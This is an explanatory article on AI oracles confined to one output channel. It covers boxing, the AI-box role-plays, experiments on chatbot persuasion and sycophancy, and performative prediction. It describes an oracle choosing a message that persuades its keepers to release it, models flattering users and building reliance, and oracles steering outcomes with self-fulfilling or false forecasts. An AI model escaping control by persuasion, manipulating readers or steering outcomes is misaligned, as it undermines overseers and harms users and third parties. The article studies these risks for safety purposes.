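# Limiting an AI system to a fixed output channel: oracles, tool calls and the influence of what they say

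## Oracles, output channels and two ways to limit a system

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. It is the simplest case of a system designed to affect the world only through one fixed interface, called its output channel. The output can be a text answer on a screen or a tool call, which is a structured request that the system writes and ordinary software carries out. The design is appealing because people make the final decision: they can check an answer, ignore it, or refuse the request.

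Suppose a fund manager asks an oracle for a company's profit next year. The oracle only returns a number, but if investors and customers trust it, the number changes how they treat the company, and so changes its profit. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) simulates this with 26 invented companies. In the simulation, publishing a forecast makes a company's profit equal to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6, with a published forecast of 6, therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The forecast would have been correct if it had not been published, but publishing it raised the profit by 30%.

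### Agents, rewards and episodes

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines agents as systems that optimise an objective function in an environment. In machine learning that objective is usually a reward, a number computed from what the system did and what happened next. Training adjusts the system towards outputs that get a higher reward. An episode is the period the reward covers. An oracle that forecasts next year's profit and is scored against the real figure has an episode of about a year, because the score can't be computed until that figure is known. If the score is a reader's rating, the episode can last only a minute.

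An agent has an incentive to do something when doing it raises the reward. The term implies nothing about feelings, but it does assume a reward, and most deployed systems run with frozen parameters and receive none. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, accept that the reward is then "a kind of fiction". They argue that it still predicts behaviour, because the system goes on acting as if it were optimising what it optimised in training. That is plausible for a system that training has strongly optimised, and less so for one that merely picked up habits that happened to score well. They also concede that this approach is less useful for predicting the behaviour of systems that reason badly or receive hostile inputs.

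An oracle need not be an agent in this sense, because a system can pick correct answers without picking actions that make correct answers easier to get. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for AI risk, sets out an informal argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that every oracle is an agent. The argument is that few of the possible answers to a question are correct, so a system that finds them is running a search with correctness as its goal, and more computing power would serve that goal. In the extreme, such an oracle might convert everything outside its box into computers. But a calculator also picks the one right answer out of many, and it does so without acquiring any resources. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on advanced AI, describes calculators as narrow, superhuman oracles. Whether an oracle also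 picks actions that make correct answers easier to get depends on how its makers built and trained it.

### What the 2012 paper concluded

LessWrong credits Bostrom with the name "oracle AI". The standard early treatment is *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which reviews the methods then available for controlling such a system. One of these is boxing, which means confining the system, physically or in software, so that nothing leaves except through the output channel. The paper also covers how to check an oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming a system to do nothing but answer, and the weaknesses of its human users, which a clever oracle could exploit through social engineering. It concludes that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

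A year later, Armstrong (2013) made both points more bluntly. Oracles are "not particularly safe", because people remain open to traps and manipulation or may come to depend on the system, but they are "strictly safer" than general AIs. The comparison makes sense if an oracle is a general AI with most of its options removed, but it holds only if people behave the same way towards both. Someone who believes that the box makes a system safe may check its answers less, which would reduce the gain in safety.

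In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) the 2012 argument appears in a harder form: if a system's aims conflict with those of its users, isolating it as an oracle gives little guarantee of safety. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns the same worry into a model. The example is driving directions. Someone asks an assistant for a route, finds that it is usually right and stops checking, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. In the model the person does what the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The number ε then moves from round to round:

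ε(next) = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades without such messages. If η = 0.01, a value from Oberman's worked example, and reliance does not fade, a hundred reliance-building messages raise ε from 0 to about 0.63.

Suppose a safety team certifies at launch that reliance is low, and then requires that no message shift behaviour by more than the current ε. Every message will pass, because the requirement is an algebraic identity in the model. But an oracle rewarded for approval over a long enough horizon does best by raising ε, and Oberman proves that the value of ε at launch does not by itself limit the person's eventual loss. Oberman calls the model "deliberately a caricature". It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, and it does not measure anyone's actual reliance. It does show why a person can always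 ignore a single answer but may not be able to ignore an oracle they have consulted for a long time.

### Three routes into the world

An oracle affects the world through the intended use of its answer, through the reactions of people who read it, and through side effects that bypass the output channel, such as drawing power and occupying hardware. The fund manager planning around the forecast is the intended use. Reactions include investors rushing to invest in the company because of the forecast, and the manager's growing habit of not checking the oracle's answers.

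Boxing addresses only side effects that bypass the output channel. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a perfect box, in which the system can affect the world only through its answers, and point out that those answers still have effects. A designer cannot block people's reactions to an answer and keep its intended use, because the same answer produces both. For example, a forecast that changed nobody's behaviour would be harmless, but there would be no reason to ask for it.

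### Fewer outputs, or a different reward

Bostrom's 2014 book separates methods that restrict what an AI can do, which he calls capability control, from those that restrict its goals, which he calls motivation selection. The encyclopedia on the EA Forum, a discussion site, lists both boxing and incentive methods under capability control. For oracles, a slightly different distinction is more useful. Designers can remove some of the possible outputs, or they can leave the outputs alone and change which ones are rewarded.

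Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the difference with a toy model. An oracle chooses one output from o₁, o₂, … oₙ and e, where e is a message that would eventually persuade its keepers to release it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so a reward-maximising oracle chooses e. The model is deliberately pessimistic, on the reasoning that a design that survives the worst case will survive milder ones.

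One repair is to prevent the oracle from sending e by letting it choose only from a short list of answers that its designers fixed in advance and believe to be safe, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a low-bandwidth oracle. The other repair leaves e available but arranges the reward so that the oracle gets none from anything the message brings about. Their version rewards the oracle only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads the answer.

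These repairs rest on different assumptions. A short list works whatever the system's aims are. Even if training has left the system pursuing something other than the reward, it cannot send e, because e is not on the list. But the designers have to be right about every item and about what a series of items could add up to, and the list limits how much the oracle can tell people, since a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A changed reward lets the oracle write answers of any length, but it protects people only if the system selects its outputs by that reward, since a system with other aims could still send e. The designers must also have found every way in which an answer's effects could feed back into its reward.

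Neither repair stops ordinary reactions. A bare "yes" to the question of whether a share price will rise can move the price.

### Proper scoring rules

Limiting a system by changing its reward requires a reward that favors accurate answers. A scoring rule gives a forecast a numerical score based on the eventual outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the theory from a 1956 result by McCarthy through applications in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

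For an oracle that returns one number, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a narrower version. Let F be the unknown quantity, here the profit, and o the oracle's answer. A rule is proper if the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F, written μ below. The usual choice is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. To see that it qualifies, split the error into (F − μ) + (μ − o), square it and take the average. The cross term drops out, because F − μ averages zero, and what remains is

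E[−(F − o)²] = −E[(F − μ)²] − (μ − o)²

The first term on the right is the spread of F, which the answer does not affect. The second is zero when o = μ and negative otherwise, so μ is the best answer. If the profit will be 4 or 8 with equal chances, the expected score is −4 for the answer 6, −5 for the answer 5 and −8 for the answer 8. The oracle does best by answering 6, even though the profit will not be 6.

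Under other penalties, the best answer may not be the mean. Suppose the profit has a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 10, so that the mean is 4. If the penalty is absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, the average penalty is 4 for answering 0 and 4.8 for answering 4. The best answer is 0, the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that a forecaster therefore needs to know the scoring function in advance or be told which statistic to report.

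The derivation took μ as given, but an oracle's answer can change the outcome it predicts. In the simulated market the profit is 4.2 + 0.6o, where o is the published forecast. Publishing 6 scores −(7.8 − 6)² = −3.24, while publishing 7 raises the profit to 8.4 and scores −1.96. Exaggerating therefore improves the score until the forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after it is announced. Another proper rule, from a family given by Armstrong and O'Rourke, is 2Fo − o². It differs from the squared-error score only by F², a term that makes no difference as long as the oracle cannot influence F. In the simulated market this score becomes 8.4o + 0.2o², which, for positive forecasts, rises without limit as the forecast rises.

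### Causal influence diagrams

What broke the derivation was a path from the answer, through its readers, to the profit. A causal influence diagram is a way to find such paths before building anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a graph of arrows without loops, whose nodes are decisions, utilities (the rewards) and everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe when it decides. For the profit oracle the diagram is

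question → answer → readers' decisions → profit → reward

with one more arrow running straight from the answer to the reward, because the score compares the answer with the profit.

A system has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a way to raise its reward. The formal definition considers a different decision that affects only one variable X, while everything else stays as it was under an optimal policy. If this changes the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has a control incentive over X. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, a graph allows a control incentive over X if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a reward. Without a path from the decision to X, the system cannot influence X, and without a path from X to a reward, influencing X gains nothing. For the other direction, they show how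 to assign numbers to any graph with such a path so that the incentive exists.

Readers' decisions and the profit both lie on such a path, so the oracle can have an incentive to influence them. The question does not lie on one, because it comes before the answer. The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If the 60% in the simulation were 0%, the diagram would be the same, but the oracle would have nothing to gain from influencing decisions or profit.

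An earlier test, from the 2019 paper that supplied the definition of an agent, was whether the system would benefit if it could set X at will. That test flags too much, including things no system can change, such as the strength of gravity. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) narrowed it to things the system's decision can affect. The profit oracle fails both tests. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues diagrammed a question-answering system and found that it had both the incentive and the ability to influence the world its answers were about.

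The diagram also helps identify repairs. In one of the 2021 examples, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click, so the system can earn more reward by making users more emotional and easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original preferences. The path through the user's changed opinions then no longer reaches the reward. By contrast, limiting the system to a short list of answers leaves every arrow in place and only reduces the number of values the decision can take.

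Removing the incentive does not remove the effect. The posts will still change some opinions, and an oracle with nothing to gain from the profit would still turn a 6 into a 7.8 by publishing its forecast. The method also depends on the true causal structure, which designers know fairly well for the reward they wrote but much less well for the public that reads the answers. The arrow from the answer to its readers also doesn't show how strong the influence is, so it is the same whether the answer sways one trader or the whole market.

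## How far AI answers move the people who read them

In a causal influence diagram, the arrow from an answer to its readers shows only that influence is possible. Experiments can measure how strong it is. An answer can change what a reader believes, the belief can change what the reader does, and the action can affect people who never saw the answer. The influence can stop at any of these steps. For example, someone may accept an argument and do nothing about it.

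### The AI-box role-plays

Before anyone ran large experiments, the best-known evidence came from games that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002 with people who were sure that no boxed AI could talk them into releasing it. He played the AI in a private text chat, and the other person played a gatekeeper with the power to let it out. They had to talk for at least two hours. The gatekeeper would get $10 in the first game, or $20 in the second, for keeping the AI in, but both gatekeepers let it out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars as stakes. He won one, lost two and stopped.

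Yudkowsky won three of the five games, which suggests that a determined person can sometimes talk someone into something they had firmly ruled out. But the games involved no actual AI, and he played the part every time. His opponents had volunteered, and both sides agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

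### From the screen to a belief

The largest experiments come from a group at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. Their final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A chat with GPT-4o moved people about 41% further than a 200-word text by the same model.

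The models persuaded mainly by supplying many facts, or apparent facts. Telling a model to concentrate on information raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Personalisation, which many people had feared most, added only 0.4 points.

One part of the study resembles an oracle with the wrong reward. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. For commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points. The false claims themselves don't seem to have increased persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes more claims also makes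 more careless ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders in live text chats, without telling participants which they were talking to. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers who worked for a British fundraising firm.

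| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Narrowing the AI's output channel in this way reduced its effect by about 30%, but the AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater who had practised against it.

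The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Safety arguments that rely on people checking an oracle's answers should allow for this, although these participants had no particular reason to check and couldn't consult a colleague. They were also paid volunteers, and their median conversation lasted 14 minutes. People may not give a political chatbot that much attention in ordinary life.

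### From a belief to an action

Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

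Other effects were smaller. In the first experiment, people donated about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, but that effect disappeared when the researchers excluded one petition about child poverty.

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on petition signing (0.05). When the researchers compared eight strategies, instructing the model to supply information worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures. The effect on opinions came mostly from people who didn't support the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who already did. A developer who tests an oracle only by asking readers whether they changed their minds could therefore miss much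 of its influence, because an answer can get people to act on views they already hold.

In one test in the 2026 comparison with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised giving by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Because the stake was only a pound, the test does not show that a chatbot could persuade someone to make a much larger decision, such as changing their will.

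*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and covered public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model, while a control group read information cards that also favoured one side. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by topic and country. The number of manipulative tactics in a conversation did not consistently predict whether the manipulation succeeded. A filter that scans an oracle's answers for manipulative phrases may therefore be a poor guide to how much those answers influence people.

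Researchers told the models what to argue for in all of these experiments. The DeepMind team also tried a milder version, in which they gave the model a hidden goal but didn't instruct it to use manipulative tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. The experiments are good evidence that current models can influence people when told to, but they don't show that a model has any aim of its own to influence its users.

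### People who never saw the answer

AI models can influence users by flattering them, even when users don't ask for it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

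The team then tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with one of two versions of a model. One version endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and the other tended to disapprove. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were about 1.5 to 3 times as large in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. Of the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% included an apology or admission of fault after the critical answer, compared with 50% after the flattering answer.

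The person who doesn't get the apology took no part in the conversation. No box or filter around the model would have protected them, because the answer affected them through the reader's own decision not to apologize.

Participants also rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If an oracle's reward is a reader's rating, that reward comes entirely from the person being flattered and leaves out any harm to the other party in the conflict. Telling readers that a machine had written the answer lowered their ratings but did not change the answer's effect on their judgment.

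The experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they cannot show how far people moved from where they would have been with no advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. They measured intentions and letters rather than what happened to the relationships, and all the participants lived in the United States. The 11 models flattered users as their developers released them, so the flattery was not an artefact of instructions. Training that rewards whatever users like would be enough to produce it, without any plan to influence users.

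### Users who hand over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the assistant, or hand over decisions that depend on their own values. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and the assistant gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. The users seemed to send these messages with few changes and come back for more.

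Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who send feedback had changed. Users rated these conversations more positively than average, which fits the experiments on flattery.

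The study mostly measures the potential for harm. Each record is a single conversation, so it can't show whether a message drafted by the assistant helped, or whether the user would have sent something similar anyway. In a few cases, users came back and said they regretted sending one, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

### Months and years

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants in the comparison with experts rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. Participants in the charity test received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and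 by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

A single conversation is weak evidence of how a system influences someone who consults it every day. In Oberman's model, reliance can build up over many rounds of advice. The closest evidence on repeated use comes from *Tailored to you* (2026), in which participants returned to a chatbot over several sessions. Their willingness to take its advice rose by 0.08 standard deviations, less than the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. Two personalised versions of the chatbot did worse than the ordinary one at first, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations, and one of them slowly caught up. This is some evidence that reliance grows with use, though it grew slowly here.

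*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. Its researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But this was a survey, not an experiment, so loneliness could also have caused the use. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and the researchers could correct for that only with a statistical model. Of those who did answer, 108, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots, which Oberman's model would call reliance fading. Neither study measured how often people follow advice they haven't checked, so neither provides the numbers that Oberman's model needs.

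### One system, millions of readers

By late 2025, according to the figures that Sharma and colleagues cite, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. At that scale, rare events become common. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and one in 2,000 went badly wrong, there would be 50,000 bad conversations every day. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.)

Small effects also add up differently when many people consult the same system. Suppose a million people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser moves their client's opinion by 2 points in a random direction. The shifts nearly cancel, so the average opinion moves by only about 0.002 points. If everyone instead consults one system that always leans the same way, the average moves by the full 2 points. Each person's opinion moves by 2 points in both cases, so no single reader would notice the difference.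 Similarly, a published forecast can move a company's profit because many people react to the same number.

Real systems lie somewhere between these cases. A model words its answers differently each time and responds to what each user tells it, and different companies' models can lean differently, though the 11 models mostly leaned the same way on flattery. A developer can also change how its model leans for everyone at once. In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would increase its persuasiveness slightly less than that update did.

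Reach may limit the influence of AI answers more than persuasiveness does. A chatbot can't persuade people who never open a conversation or who leave after one message, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the amount of exposure varies far more than the effect per exposure. The effect also depends on what people would otherwise have read. If the alternative is a misleading leaflet, a chatbot that argues for one side with mostly accurate facts might leave its readers better informed. Nobody has yet measured that net effect across a population. The experiments described here compare AI conversations with neutral chats, cards or human persuaders, and were not designed to measure it.

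## Predictions that change their own outcome

For a single question, the reaction function gives the outcome that follows from each possible answer once people have read it. In the simulated market of Armstrong and O'Rourke, the company on course to earn 6 has the reaction function

f(p) = 4.2 + 0.6p

where p is the announced profit. If the oracle announces 6 and then corrects its forecast to the resulting 7.8, the profit rises to 8.88, and correcting the forecast to 8.88 raises the profit to about 9.53. Each correction closes 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5, which is the only forecast that comes true once announced: 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A self-consistent answer like this one is a fixed point of the reaction function, a value for which f(p) = p.

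An oracle that announces 10.5 is exactly right, but the profit is 75% higher than it would have been without the forecast. Comparing forecasts with results would not reveal this influence.

Other forecasts make their own outcome less likely. If a traffic service predicts a delay, some drivers take another road and the delay shrinks. In an invented example, a road would have a delay of 10 minutes without a forecast, and each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the real delay by half a minute. A forecast of p minutes then produces a real delay of f(p) = 10 − 0.5p minutes. Forecasting 10 minutes produces a delay of 5, and forecasting 5 produces 7.5. Only a forecast of 6 minutes and 40 seconds matches the real delay.

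Both answers are easy to find because the examples supply the reaction function, which real questions don't. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) considers a system that only predicts its next observation. If people read its predictions, the correct ones are those that confirm themselves, and its designers would need to understand the world very well to foresee them.

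### Whether a self-consistent answer exists

Economists argued about such forecasts long before anyone proposed an oracle. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, answered Morgenstern by showing that a published forecast can come true as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

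Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function is a curve from the left side of the square to the right side, so it starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve is continuous and stays within the square, it must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

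The argument works only if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both stay within the same fixed range. Profits have no fixed ceiling. If publishing a forecast added 100% of it to the company's profit instead of 60%, the profit would always be 4.2 above the forecast, so no forecast could be correct.

Real reactions to a forecast can also change abruptly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold, so two nearly identical forecasts can lead to different outcomes. In the paper's simplest case, the true probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. No single forecast can match the true probability, but an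 oracle that announces 50% half the time and slightly more than 50% the other half is right on average.

Perdomo proves that randomising in this way always works if the outcomes lie in a bounded range. By publishing forecasts and observing the results, a learning algorithm can arrive at a randomised forecaster whose errors average out, overall and within subgroups specified beforehand. It does not need to know the reaction function in advance or assume that it is continuous. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, as fast as in ordinary statistics. Morgenstern was therefore wrong that influence rules out accurate forecasting. But in the threshold example, the accurate oracle leaves the event a coin toss, with an average squared error of about 0.25. An oracle that announced 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, for an average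 squared error of 0.01.

### Stable answers and optimal answers

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. They distinguish two ways a predictive model can succeed. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using it. A model is optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is judged on the data that result from its own use. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a stable answer is the same as a self-consistent one for an oracle that can announce any probabilities and is scored by a strictly proper rule.

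Correcting the company forecast from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 amounts to repeatedly retraining on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that ordinary retraining like this converges to a stable model when the loss function is well behaved and people do not react too strongly to the predictions. For a forecast of one number with squared error, the condition is that raising the forecast by 1 changes the outcome by less than 1. The company meets this condition because its profit changes by only 0.6.

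A developer can test whether a model is stable by checking whether any other model fits the existing data better. Testing whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would have reacted to models that nobody has used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since a stable model brings about data that no other model fits better.

The 2020 paper uses a biased coin to show that the self-consistent forecast can differ from the one with the smallest average error. The chance of heads depends on a known feature of the coin and on the forecast. As an illustration, the reaction function for one type of coin could be f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. The self-consistent forecast is then 75%, since announcing it makes the true chance 75%. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 83.3%, although announcing it makes the true chance only 76.7%.

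The average squared error is again the spread of the outcome, here f(1 − f), plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. At 75% there is no gap, and the error is 0.1875. At 83.3% the gap adds 0.0044, but the coin now lands heads 76.7% of the time, which lowers the spread by 0.0086, so the error falls to 0.1833. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can reduce error: learning, which fits the world as it is, and steering, which pushes the world towards a state that is easier to fit.

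Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss function is strongly curved and people react mildly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither property implies the other. In Perdomo's threshold example, the forecaster that is right on average has nearly the largest possible error.

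Much of this research aims for the optimal model, on the assumption that users want a smaller loss. That assumption is dangerous for an oracle, because an optimal oracle will give a false answer whenever doing so makes the outcome predictable enough to lower its overall loss.

### Why a reward for accuracy can favour a false answer

Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022) show in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* that the coin example is typical. They begin with questions that have several self-consistent answers. Suppose p and q are two of these, q is higher than p, and announcing p earns more if the event happens than if it does not. Announcing p would then have a higher expected score if the event had probability q than if it had probability p. At probability q, announcing q would score higher still, because the rule is strictly proper. Every self-consistent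 answer above p therefore scores better than p. If p instead earns more when the event does not happen, every self-consistent answer below p scores better, by the same argument. Under a rule that treats the event and its absence alike, such as squared error, the self-consistent answer farther from 50% always scores better.

They then show that the best-scoring answer is usually not self-consistent, even when exactly one self-consistent answer exists. They compare the oracle to a trader who buys securities that pay $1 if a candidate wins. A trader who cannot affect the election stops buying when the price reaches the candidate's real chance of winning. If buying raises that chance, the trader has a reason to keep buying at a small loss, because each purchase makes the earlier ones more valuable. The final price is then higher than the trader's own estimate of the candidate's chance.

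For squared error, the size of the overstatement follows a short formula. If the best answer p lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how much the outcome moves when the answer moves. For the coin, the slope is 0.2 and the answer is 33.3 points above 50%, so the forecast overstates the chance by 6.7 points. An honest answer can be best only if the slope there is zero or the answer is exactly 50%. Treutlein and colleagues prove that if nature draws a smooth reaction function at random, this has probability zero.

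The logarithmic rule, the usual training objective for language models, limits the error to about 0.22 times the slope, compared with 0.5 times for squared error. If people's reactions have a slope of a quarter, the best-scoring answer with this rule can be off by about five percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 random reaction functions in which the outcome probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. The best-scoring forecast missed the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. These are toy settings, and the reaction functions do not come from data on how people respond.

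For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that keep the error as small as desired, provided the designer knows a limit on how strongly people react. These rules are impractical because they penalize some mistakes far more than others. To keep the error below one percentage point when the slope is at most 0.5, the version in the 2022 post penalizes a small mistake near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as an equal mistake near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that achieves this for two outcomes is similarly lopsided, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can push the error arbitrarily close to zero. Even the lopsided rules give the oracle a reason to choose one self-consistent answer over another.

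### When several answers would come true

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how much money the startup gets and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 10%, 80% or 90%, the announced figure becomes the actual probability. Small errors shrink around 10% and 90%, so a forecaster who starts near either figure and keeps correcting the answer ends up there. Small errors grow around 80%, so a forecaster who starts slightly below it slides to 10%, and one who starts slightly above it climbs to 90%.

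The founder's question doesn't determine which number the oracle should give, so an oracle that must give one number has to choose. Choosing 90% over 10% would help bring about her success, so the choice is an act, even though the oracle has only answered a question truthfully. Heitzig worries that whatever rule a system uses to make such choices, it could learn to use that rule for its own ends, for example to bring about the more predictable worlds that Krueger and colleagues warned about in 2020.

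A reward for accuracy gives the oracle no reason to choose the answer that is good for the founder. The table shows the squared error calculated with Heitzig's reaction function for the startup.

| Announced chance of success | Chance after the announcement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

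The false announcements of certain failure and certain success tie for the best score, so an oracle with this reward would have no reason to prefer either outcome.

In a similar example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the prediction. The self-consistent answers are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the real chance 94.6% and gives an average error of 0.054. The best low forecast is about 3%, with an average error of 0.078. The logarithmic rule penalises false certainty heavily, but the best forecast under it is still about 97%, which leads to a run about 94% of the time.

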